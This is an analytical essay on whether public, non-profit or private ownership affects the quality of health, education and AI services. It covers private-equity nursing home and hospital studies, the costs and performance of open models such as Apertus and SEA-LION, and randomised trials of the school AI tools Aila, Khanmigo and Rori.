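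The theory also predicts that the worst cuts will fall on people who can't complain. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, a Swedish study, describes earlier research in which for-profit homes did tend to give lower-quality care to residents who had dementia or no living relatives. But according to the study, most of this literature compares different homes at a single moment, and homes differ in many ways besides who owns them.

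### Following a provider through a sale

Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing an institution before and after its owner changes. Many such studies concern private equity firms, which buy businesses largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within three to seven years.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines about 12,400 American nursing homes, 1,674 of which private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017. All the homes were already for-profit, so the study compares private equity firms with other for-profit owners and does not cover non-profits. The data include 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance for Americans aged 65 and over.

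After a sale, the homes' patients were healthier on arrival, perhaps because the new owners preferred patients who cost less to look after. A before-and-after comparison, even with adjustments, showed deaths rising by only 0.3 percentage points, or 2%. To get round the change in patients, the researchers used distance. People tend to pick a nearby home, and someone who lives five miles closer to a private equity home is 2.6 percentage points more likely to enter one. Living closer has almost nothing to do with how ill a person is, so the researchers could compare people who lived nearer with those farther away and attribute any difference in deaths to the homes they entered.

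By this method, going to a private equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. A further calculation gave an increase of 2.3 points for the average patient, with a standard error of 1.0, so the true figure could be close to zero or above 4. Some patients did slightly better in private equity homes.

Cuts to nursing explain only a small part of the rise in deaths. Front-line nursing hours per patient fell by about 3% after a sale, while hours of the more highly trained registered nurses rose by about 10%. Using other research on staffing, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the front-line cuts would add about 0.25 percentage points to the death rate, roughly an eighth of the total rise. Spending on interest more than tripled, which may have left less money for care.

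*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) measured the change at 51 hospitals after private equity firms bought them, and subtracted the change over the same years at 259 similar hospitals that kept their owners. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that affected all hospitals alike, such as a national campaign against infections. The data covered 4.8 million Medicare hospital stays between 2009 and 2019.

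Hospital-acquired harms to patients rose by 25.4% relative to the comparison group, or by 4.6 per 10,000 stays (interval 2.0 to 7.2). Falls rose by 27%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals placed 16% fewer of them. Hospitals had no financial reason to exaggerate these harms, because Medicare pays less to hospitals that report more of them.

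In-hospital mortality, by contrast, fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to the other hospitals, but the difference had disappeared 30 days after discharge. The hospitals bought by private equity firms were admitting slightly younger patients and transferring 12% more of them to other hospitals, which can move deaths into those hospitals' figures. The study's design also can't remove every bias, because the firms don't choose hospitals at random.

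Other studies of private equity are less negative. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were 1.4 percentage points lower after private equity firms bought hospitals, with no clear change for four other conditions. Kannan and colleagues think healthier patients may explain the improvement. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought family doctors' practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits, while the mix of patients stayed the same. The mix did change in maternity care. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) found that bought hospitals lost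 12% of their market share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

### Veterans and the choice of ambulance

The best evidence for public provision comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals and employs its own doctors. Veterans over 65 can use these hospitals or private ones that accept Medicare. *Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2022) studied 401,319 emergency ambulance rides by these veterans between 2001 and 2014.

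When a veteran calls for help, the dispatcher sends one of several local ambulance companies, some of which take veterans to VA hospitals more often than others do. Which company comes is close to random and has little to do with how ill the caller is, so comparing veterans from the same postcode who got different companies comes close to a randomised trial. Going to a VA hospital rather than another hospital cut deaths within 28 days by 4.5 percentage points, or 46%, though the interval is wide, from 1.1 to 8.0 points. Spending was 21% lower.

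The usual method of adjusting for recorded illness gave a smaller benefit, about 2.4 points. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to sicker veterans choosing the VA, a selection bias that made this public provider look worse than it was.

The VA differs from private hospitals in more than ownership. Its doctors earn salaries, so they gain nothing from extra procedures, and the system centres on primary care (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Study suggests veterans are more likely to survive after receiving emergency care*, 2022). Its staff have also shared electronic records since the mid-1990s. Chan and colleagues tested the effect of shared records indirectly. After federal laws began to push private hospitals towards electronic records and coordinated care, patients taken by ambulance to their usual private hospital had a survival advantage of 1.9 points, up from almost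 none. If shared records and familiar doctors produce a good part of the VA's advantage, private hospitals could gain that part by copying them.

Public hospitals don't always do better than private ones. Chan and colleagues cite a study of American military mothers who gave birth in two different hospitals because they had moved house. It found fewer complications in private hospitals, at higher cost. Herrera and colleagues found no clear difference between public providers and private ones, whether for-profit or non-profit, but rated only one of the 15 reviews they examined as fully reliable. Very weak evidence from poorer countries suggested fewer deaths in private care.

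### Non-profits that follow the money

A non-profit that keeps its surplus might still pursue income as hard as a company does. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, tested this using a change in government payments meant to improve care for the poor. He found that managers of private non-profit hospitals responded to the new incentives as strongly as managers of for-profit ones, and were no more altruistic.

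Government hospitals behaved differently because local governments cut their subsidies when the hospitals' income rose. NBER's *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care* reports that California hospitals received several billion federal dollars in the programme's first five years, and virtually none of it bought more medical care.

*Hospital ownership and cost and quality of care* (2001) also challenges the case for non-profits. It followed Medicare patients with four common conditions and found no difference by ownership in survival, physical or mental functioning, or whether patients could go on living at home, though for-profit hospitals cost Medicare more. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that heart attack patients in for-profit hospitals had slightly fewer deaths (6.26% against 6.53%) but more unplanned returns to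 hospital within 30 days, so which type of hospital did better depends on the outcome measured.

These results are compatible with a small average gap in quality, because a manager can pursue every available payment and still spend more of the money on nurses. Horwitz, in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, also found a lasting difference in which services hospitals offer. Across more than 30 services between 1988 and 2000, for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals specialised according to each service's profitability, and differences in their aims explained this better than differences in their access to capital.

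### Colleges

American for-profit colleges have a worse record than for-profit hospitals. *The For-Profit Postsecondary School Sector* (Deming, Goldin and Katz, 2011) found that six years after enrolling, for-profit college students had higher unemployment, lower earnings, much larger debts and more loan defaults than similar students elsewhere. The for-profit colleges were better at keeping students through the first year and getting them through short courses, so they would have looked like the better schools if judged only on completion.

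For-profit colleges take more older, poorer and minority students, so selection is a serious worry here too, and adjusting for background can't capture everything that leads someone to choose one college over another. One experiment avoided this problem by sending employers invented résumés with the type of college assigned at random, a design described in *The Role of the For-Profit Sector in Higher Education*, from the education research centre CAPSEE. In *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, which reports the results, a business degree from a for-profit online college drew 22% fewer callbacks than one from an unselective public college. For-profit credentials also did worse for health jobs, except where the job required outside proof of quality such as a licence. The experiment measures what employers believe, which may differ from what the colleges teach, but it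 suggests that an independent check can make a college's ownership matter less.

### What carries over to software

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI. Each extra nursing home resident needs more hours of staff time, so an owner who cuts those hours saves money every day. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a company that has built a careful triage tool for a thousand people saves little by giving a worse one to the next million. But computing costs do grow with use, and so does the cost of employing people to read conversations or review alerts about distressed pupils. An owner has the same reason to cut these as to cut nursing hours, and patients and pupils are no more likely to notice. The nursing home evidence is therefore most relevant to products that depend on human reviewers, and least relevant to an image-reading device that runs unattended in a hospital.

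A hospital can favour profitable patients by admitting fewer Medicaid mothers. A chatbot maker has little reason to turn anyone away, because copying software costs little. But it can spend less on the languages, ages and illnesses of people who bring in little money, so that they get worse answers.

Studies like these would be hard to repeat for AI. Private equity firms bought nursing homes in different years, so researchers could compare those homes with others that had not changed hands. When a developer replaces the model behind a tutor, every pupil may get the new version on the same day, leaving no comparison group. There are also too few non-profit AI makers to compare as a group. Testing Khanmigo against a company's tutor would compare only two organisations, and Khanmigo itself relies on a Google model.

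Researchers can put the same case to two chatbots, whereas they can't send the same patient to two hospitals on the same night. This removes selection bias from the comparison of the chatbots' answers without the ambulance and distance methods used in hospital studies. Such tests can also reveal differences far larger than the gaps between owners, such as the one between ChatGPT Health's answers on severe asthma and on textbook emergencies. By comparison, an average advantage of 2% or 8% for one kind of owner is of little use to a hospital choosing a product. The tests do miss what happens afterwards, including whether the patient follows the advice and whether a human reviewer still reads the conversation.

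Government pays about three-quarters of nursing homes' income, yet after private equity firms bought homes, their quality ratings fell while admissions rose by 3.3%. The fall in ratings came entirely from homes that relied more than most on Medicare. Medicare didn't choose the homes it paid for, but a school district or hospital chooses the AI it buys and can ask for evidence first. Pupils and patients still have as little say as nursing home residents. Deming and colleagues' study of colleges shows why a district should ask for evidence of learning, since a tutor that keeps pupils logged in and finishing exercises may still teach them little.

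The VA's record is more relevant to who uses a tool than to who builds it. If shared records and continuity of care explain much of its advantage, a well-connected public hospital may use a company's product more safely than a fragmented private hospital would use a charity's.

Duggan's findings apply most directly to AI because they are about money rather than medicine. They suggest that a non-profit will chase users as hard as a company does if its funder pays it per user. If a health ministry gives public hospitals a grant for safer AI, local governments may cut the hospitals' budgets by the same amount.

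## Can public and non-profit bodies build such AI without the large companies, and keep control of it?

The hospitals and colleges in those comparisons mostly owned their buildings and employed their own staff. A health ministry or charity building a triage chatbot usually does not own the most expensive part, the base model. A charity that does build a base model may later sell it or become a company.

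### What it costs to train, adapt and run a model

To train a base model from scratch, engineers feed it trillions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) while thousands of specialised chips adjust its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its answers. Switzerland has done this with public money. In September 2025, its two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released a model called Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report training it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The main run for the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. They estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips.

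The total cost is harder to establish. Electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the public contribution at over 10 million chip-hours, including some for research into specialised models, plus money from the institutes' governing board and the telecoms company Swisscom. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity complained that the project cost ten million francs. The next round of training will draw on 20 million francs of federal funding, according to Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus*.

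Most public builders start from a model that someone else has trained. They can do so because some developers release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, is built this way. The government announced S$70 million in 2023 for the programme behind it. For *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the developers trained two models from the chip maker NVIDIA further on regional languages, using 32 chips for 114 hours on the smaller and 187 hours on the larger.

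The table prices these jobs at $3 per chip-hour, an assumed rent. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Job | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Train Apertus's 70-billion-parameter version, main run | 6,000,000 | $18 million |
| Train SEA-LION's larger model further | 6,000 | $18,000 |
| Train SEA-LION's smaller model further | 3,700 | $11,000 |
| Keep one eight-chip server running for a year | 70,000 | $210,000 |

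The further training took about a thousandth of the computing that Apertus needed. These sums leave out staff, data, failed experiments and the later training that teaches a model to hold a conversation. For an adapted model, those probably cost far more than the chips. Even so, a national health service or a medium-sized charity can afford to adapt a model.

Running costs are easier to overlook. A server costs the same whether or not anyone is using it, so a small service may save money by paying a hosting company for each answer. A public body that downloads a free model also has to hire people to maintain it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models. High computing costs came first, at 27%, followed by security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and difficulty of deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models weren't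 good enough.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A public body that can't use a Chinese model, for security or political reasons, should therefore expect to be about six months behind, not three.

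Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. None of these indexes measures medical safety, such as whether a chatbot sends an asthma patient to hospital.

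The gap also widens if a builder keeps the same model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because nobody had released a better open model. A health service that adopts today's best open-weight model and keeps it for two years will end up two years further behind. How often it can replace and retest the model matters more than the gap on the first day.

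The strongest open models are also too large for modest equipment. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Open-weight models are also only partly open. Of 16 notable releases Mozilla examined, none came with the full recipe for its training data, so a hospital could run any of these models but could not find out what data the model was trained on.

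### What the public models can do

Apertus avoids that last problem because its makers published the data, the code and the intermediate versions. But it is much weaker than companies' models of the same size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 69.6%, against 87.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3. Its average in coding and mathematics was 54.4, against Llama's 74.3.

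Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the national programme that makes SEA-LION, said in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that full openness rules out some data and so lowers performance. That can't fully explain Apertus's result, because OLMo 2, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is equally open and less than half the size, and it scored 77.9% on the same exam. About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, and on a multilingual version of the exam it scored slightly higher than OLMo 2, 62.7% against 61.3%.

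An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added images, audio and better reasoning. The digital agency Liip compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in a service that answers questions about the city of Zurich. Luna won six questions, Apertus won two, and twelve were ties. In Liip's earlier test, the first Apertus lost to an older OpenAI model nine to three, with eight ties. Twenty questions is a very small test. Liip still doesn't use Apertus for clients, and CSCS (2026) quotes one of the project's leaders saying that Apertus isn't meant to compete with companies' best models.

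In *MeditronFO* (2026), Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues at EPFL further trained Apertus on about 534,000 medical questions and answers. Its average score on five medical tests rose from 48.4% to 54.6%, closing 40% of the gap to MedGemma, a Google medical model with fewer than half as many parameters. On a separate test of written health advice, it improved most at referring emergencies, by 20 to 25 points, although part of the overall improvement on that test came from longer answers.

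The same training made Apertus and three other models worse at following instructions, lowering their scores on a standard test by 18 to 31 points. That is a serious defect in a safety-critical application, because its maker often writes the safeguards as standing instructions to the base model. The work was also not fully independent of the large companies, because a model released by OpenAI wrote the training answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say their models are not for clinical use.

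SEA-LION's larger model improved from 49.3 to 63.4 on a test of Southeast Asian language skills, but it kept NVIDIA's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, the smaller model's tokeniser produced about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser. Computing costs rise with the number of tokens, so a Tamil speaker's question costs more to answer, and less of a long conversation fits into the model's memory. AI Singapore can't fix this cheaply, because a new tokeniser would require changing parameters that NVIDIA trained.

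It can change supplier, though. Earlier SEA-LION versions were built on models by Meta, Google and Alibaba, according to *OpenSeal (2026)*, and one was built on Apertus. A public body that keeps its own data and tests can replace the base model.

### Renting a commercial model

The alternative is to rent a company's model. The builder's application sends each question to the company's servers, and the builder pays for the tokens used, as with England's lesson planner Aila. The builder gets a stronger model at once and has no servers to run. Mozilla notes that suppliers of closed models also tend to provide what hospitals need for privacy, such as compliance with American health-privacy law and an option to store no data. For a small charity, renting may be safer than running a badly maintained server of its own.

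Falling prices have so far favoured organisations that rent AI models. Over 45 months, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, whose organisation promotes open models, says cheap models can handle many routine tasks for up to 50 times less than the best. But suppliers can also raise prices, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in August 2026, when it raised its charge for generated text by between 2.3 and 4.6 times. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so a customer could move the same model to another host, whereas a customer of a closed supplier would have to switch models and retest the whole application.

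Sudden version changes are a bigger problem for safety. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT the same day, then brought one back for paying users after they complained. Business customers who rent models directly can usually stay on one version, but only until the supplier retires it. A triage service that passed its tests on that version then has to repeat them on a new one, on the supplier's timetable. If the service downloads a model's parameters instead, it can keep using the version it tested for as long as it likes.

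A supplier can agree by contract not to train on patients' conversations or keep them, but a court can still order it to keep them. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The order did not cover customers whose contracts provided for no storage at all. The Swiss canton of Ticino avoided this problem by running Apertus itself to translate sensitive documents, as EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes.

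### Two non-profits that changed

Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded edX in 2012 as a non-profit that put university courses online, many of them free. It competed with Coursera, a company that could raise money from investors. In 2021 the universities sold edX to 2U, a listed education company, for $800 million. 2U promised to keep free access to courses and protect learners' data. It had borrowed heavily to pay for the purchase, and in July 2024 it filed for bankruptcy. It emerged from bankruptcy owned by its lenders.

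Charity law worked as intended here, since the $800 million went to a non-profit that the two universities control. That non-profit also kept responsibility for the open-source software that edX runs on. But learners and partner universities had joined a charity's platform and now depended on an indebted company. edX lacked capital, the weakness that Hansmann's theory predicts for non-profits, and an AI builder needs much more capital than a course platform does.

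In 2019 OpenAI, originally a non-profit, created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. In December 2024 it proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

In October 2025 the two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead. The business became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the limit on investors' returns was removed. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and the sole right to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission. The foundation's safety committee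 can stop a release.

The foundation therefore still has legal control, and far more money than before. It is less certain that it would use that control against the company's interests, since almost the same people sat on both boards when the change took effect, though the attorneys general required some separation within a year. The events of November 2023 also give reason for doubt. The non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and he was back within five days.

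### What can hold a mission in place

Lawyers have several devices for tying an organisation to its purpose, and these two cases show why a founder might want more than one.

An *asset lock* stops owners from taking an organisation's property for themselves. British community interest companies have one by law. They may pay shareholders at most 35% of their distributable profits, and may give assets away only to another locked body or for the community's benefit. But they may sell assets at full market value, which is roughly what edX did. The proceeds of such a sale stay locked, but the service and its patients or pupils pass to the buyer.

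*Charity regulators* can stop a sale or attach conditions, and without them OpenAI's foundation might have lost control of the company. They mostly ask whether the charity got a fair price and whether its money will still serve its charitable purpose. They have no expertise in judging whether an AI tutor teaches well or a chatbot recognises an asthma attack, and no regulator can force an insolvent charity to carry on.

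A *golden share* gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, such as a sale or a change of purpose, however few ordinary shares the holder has. The foundation's right to appoint OpenAI's directors is a similar power. A health ministry could ask for a golden share in a company that builds its triage software. Governments in Europe have less freedom to do this than they once had, because the EU's highest court has struck down several state golden shares as barriers to investment, including Britain's in the airport operator BAA in 2003. A veto also gives no protection if the minister who holds it wants the deal to go through.

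*Open licences* keep released models available even if their makers later change their minds. Apertus carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, and its makers can't withdraw that permission for copies already released. If Switzerland stopped funding the project, a hospital could keep running its copy. But the licence doesn't oblige anyone to fix faults, pay for servers or release the next version. It also lets others remove the safeguards and offer the result to the public.

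All four devices bind organisations more than governments. A legislature can abolish its own AI agency or change its purpose, and an open licence is the only protection likely to survive such a decision.

### Money from the AI companies

A public or non-profit body may keep its legal status and still come to depend on a supplier's donations. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation. According to Quartz (2026), the foundation contributes grant money and programme design, and Anthropic contributes technical staff time and credits for using Claude. The announcement doesn't break down the $200 million into cash and credits.

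The largest part of the money will go to health in low- and middle-income countries, including malaria and tuberculosis forecasts, the search for vaccines, and tools that help front-line health workers and patients make diagnosis and treatment decisions. The education part covers tutoring and career guidance for American pupils, and apps that teach basic reading and arithmetic in sub-Saharan Africa and India. Anthropic says it is working in areas that markets alone won't serve. That fairly describes a reading app for children whose parents can't pay, and many of these services might not exist without the money.

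Credits, unlike cash, can only buy the donor's product. A charity that builds a tutor on free Claude access will write its instructions and safeguards around that model. When the credits run out, it must either pay for access or rebuild the tutor on something else and test it again. Khan Academy's reliance on Google puts it in a similar position. A charity can reduce the risk by asking for part of the gift in cash and by running its tests on a second model from the start.

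The partnership will also produce datasets and *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions, for health tasks, maths tutoring and college advising. Anthropic promises to release the education ones publicly, the first in 2026. Both fields badly need shared tests, and publishing them lets outsiders find their flaws. But Anthropic will be helping to write tests that are used to score its own models. The tests would be more useful to an independent checker if clinicians and teachers with no stake in the result wrote some of the questions and kept them private.

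## What have public and non-profit bodies built for schools, and did it work?

Public bodies and charities have put AI into schools, mostly by building an application on a rented base model. Researchers have tested three such products in randomised trials: Aila, a lesson planner from England; Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor; and Rori, a maths tutor in Ghana. Other governments have paid companies to build AI for schools, and two of those projects ended in a bankruptcy and a lawsuit.

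### Aila, built by a public body

Oak National Academy gives schools in England free lessons and teaching materials online. The Department for Education (DfE) launched it as a public body in September 2022 and promised to keep monitoring its effect on companies that sell similar materials (DfE, *Oak National Academy Market Impact Assessment*). Two years later Oak released Aila, which teachers, not pupils, use to draft lesson plans, slides, worksheets and quizzes.

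Oak National Academy's official description, *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, dates from December 2024. A teacher types in a subject, an age group or a lesson title, and the software searches a database drawn from Oak's roughly 10,000 lessons for similar ones. A model from the company Cohere ranks the matches, and the teacher can pick one as the basis for the new lesson. The software then sends that lesson, the teacher's messages, the plan so far and Oak's standing instructions to a commercial model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4o. This technique, *retrieval-augmented generation*, gives the model a trustworthy text to work from, so it relies less on what it learned in training.

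The model writes the plan section by section, and the teacher agrees or changes each part. Oak chose not to include a button that produces a whole lesson at once. A separate copy of a language model, which has no knowledge of the context, classifies the result as safe, in need of guidance, or toxic. If it labels a lesson toxic, Aila stops and explains why, and the teacher can appeal. The separation presumably helps because a teacher who gets the first model to write something unsuitable has not influenced the second. Oak publishes the code and runs automatic evaluations to compare base models, so it can switch to a better one.

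According to Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*, Oak estimated at the launch that Aila saved teachers about three and a half hours a week, based on research with around 60 teachers. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in schools, then paid for an independent test, which the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran in 86 schools during the autumn term of 2025. Teachers of Years 3 to 6 (pupils aged 7 to 11) were randomly assigned to plan with or without Aila for ten weeks.

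Teachers in the Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, roughly 49 minutes less than the 3.3 hours the other teachers spent. A panel judged the Aila group's materials to be no worse. Schools Week reported before the trial that the panel would not know which plans involved AI. The trial did not test what pupils learned.

The time saving looks large given how little teachers used Aila. Four in five tried it, but they used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and less as the term went on. If a primary teacher gives around 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two lessons, and each would have to save nearly half an hour. This is possible if teachers used Aila only for lessons they had to write from scratch, its intended purpose. But teachers recorded their own hours in diaries and knew which group they were in. The researchers also asked both groups not to look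 for new resources on Oak's website, which may have slowed control teachers who normally rely on it.

Teachers who were new to the job or unsure of a subject benefited most. Many teachers preferred other AI tools, which both groups were free to use, and fewer than one in five thought Aila had meaningfully changed their planning or teaching. An earlier trial funded by the same charity found that secondary school science teachers saved 31% of their preparation time with ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Aila. The two trials covered different ages and subjects, so they can't show which tool saves more time, but they provide no evidence that a purpose-built public planner saves more than a general commercial chatbot.

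### Khanmigo, built by a charity

Khanmigo appears beside the exercises on Khan Academy's website and asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Khan Academy supplied usage data but did not design or run the study.

Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in the daily remedial maths sessions that pupils below grade level already attended. The other grades carried on as before, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without a chatbot. The study therefore compares the whole package with ordinary remedial teaching and can't isolate the AI tutor's effect.

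Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) more in a school year, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 52nd percentile. The effect was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more, but the difference between the years could be due to chance. The overall effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The researchers also registered the state's annual test as a main outcome and, as of August 2026, were still waiting for results. The state results will matter because Khan Academy uses pupils' scores on the trial's test, but not on the state test, to choose their exercises.

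Little of the gain seems to have come from the AI. An hour of practice raised scores by about as much as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Among pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more, but extra conversations with it made no difference to the improvement of pupils at the same level of mastery.

The pupils hardly talked to it. Nearly all, 96%, sent at least one message, but the typical pupil wrote to Khanmigo on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which he or she made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages from the second year:

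| What the pupil sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task chat, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Pupils may give bare answers because the tutor keeps asking them questions, so the first row doesn't prove that they were making little effort. In January 2026 Khan Academy also made the tutor more prominent by having the chat window open automatically, but the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote.

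In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan accepts that pupils seldom used Khanmigo but prefers a larger figure for the gain, 0.14, which he describes as the result for pupils who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated that figure by dividing the second-year effect on everyone in the chosen grades, 0.084, by the share of time those pupils still attended, about 0.6. They did not compare only the pupils who stayed, because pupils leave the sessions when their maths improves, and those who remain are the ones the programme helped least. If pupils who left kept some of the benefit, the true figure is lower than 0.14.

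The programme costs about $15 per pupil a year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations but costs several thousand dollars per pupil. For a district that already staffs remedial sessions, a small gain from the $15 programme may well be worth having, whether or not the AI contributes to it.

Khan has called the tutor a "non-event" for students (LA School Report). Khan Academy has since rebuilt its practice pages so that Khanmigo offers help during an exercise, and it planned to give the new version to all its partner districts in summer 2026, after the trial had ended. The redesign may produce better results, but Khan told Chalkbeat (2026) that "investing in the human systems" would make the biggest difference.

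### Rori, built by a school network

Rori teaches pupils maths for free over WhatsApp, so it works on a basic smartphone with a weak connection. Pupils work through more than 500 short lessons and can write to it in ordinary language. When they are stuck, they get a hint and then a worked solution. Its maker, Rising Academies, runs and supports schools in West Africa and Rwanda. Dalberg, a consultancy, calls Rising a "social enterprise", a label that both charities and companies use, so Rori is non-profit only in a loose sense.

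Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori in 11 of Rising's own schools in Ghana. Pupils in five randomly chosen schools used it for two half-hour sessions a week, supervised by a teacher. Between February and August 2023, their scores on a 35-point test rose by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 points in the other six schools. The researchers estimate the effect at 0.36 standard deviations, which they compare to an extra year of learning, for about $5 per pupil.

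That is several times Khanmigo's effect, but the evidence is much weaker. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools to Rori but analysed the results as if they had assigned each pupil separately. Pupils at one school share teachers and circumstances, so 40 of them provide less information than 40 pupils from 40 schools. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), the starting scores of pupils in the same group had a correlation of 0.09. With about 43 pupils per school, the usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + 42 × 0.09, or about 4.8, and makes the margin of error 2.2 times as wide. The extra gain could then be roughly zero to six points. The correction is rough, because gains may cluster less than starting scores do.

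Pupils in the Rori schools were also more likely to miss the second test. Of the 336 who took the first test, 100 missed the second, compared with 60 of 301 in the other schools. The pupils who missed it had lower scores on the first test. If they would also have gained less, their absence makes Rori look more effective than it was.

Two of the researchers planned a follow-up in 17 schools, including government schools, for early 2025. According to their registration, staff made frequent monitoring visits during the first study, and nobody yet knew whether other schools could manage without these visits. The registration includes no results. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* outlines a larger trial with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils, which should be more conclusive.

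### England's tutors, commissioned from companies

The British government has turned to companies for AI that pupils will use themselves. In January 2026 it promised AI tutors for schools by the end of 2027. The UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* got its figure by counting the pupils in Years 9 to 11 who receive free school meals. By April the planned tools covered only Years 9 and 10, but the figure had not changed (UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). It is an upper limit on how many pupils might benefit, not an estimate of how many will use the tools.

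The April announcement offered £300,000 each to up to eight organisations, called Pioneers, to design tutors with teachers and try them in schools under supervision. The tutors must meet DfE's product safety standards. The government's page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, puts the number of winners at eight. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* lists only the six British firms that the government publicised: Eedi, ElevenLabs, Learn Anything, Medly AI, Zero Gravity and Pearson, which is working with Anthropic. The other two in the June award were Flint and Google.

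A few weeks later, a modification notice listed PA Consulting in Google's place, according to *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026). The government would not discuss the negotiations, but said it would not offer one supplier better terms than the others and moves to the next suitable bidder when it can't agree terms. Google did not answer Kenney's questions. The episode suggests that a government can insist on common terms with a very large supplier, at least when it has seven other suppliers and the sum at stake is trivial to the large one.

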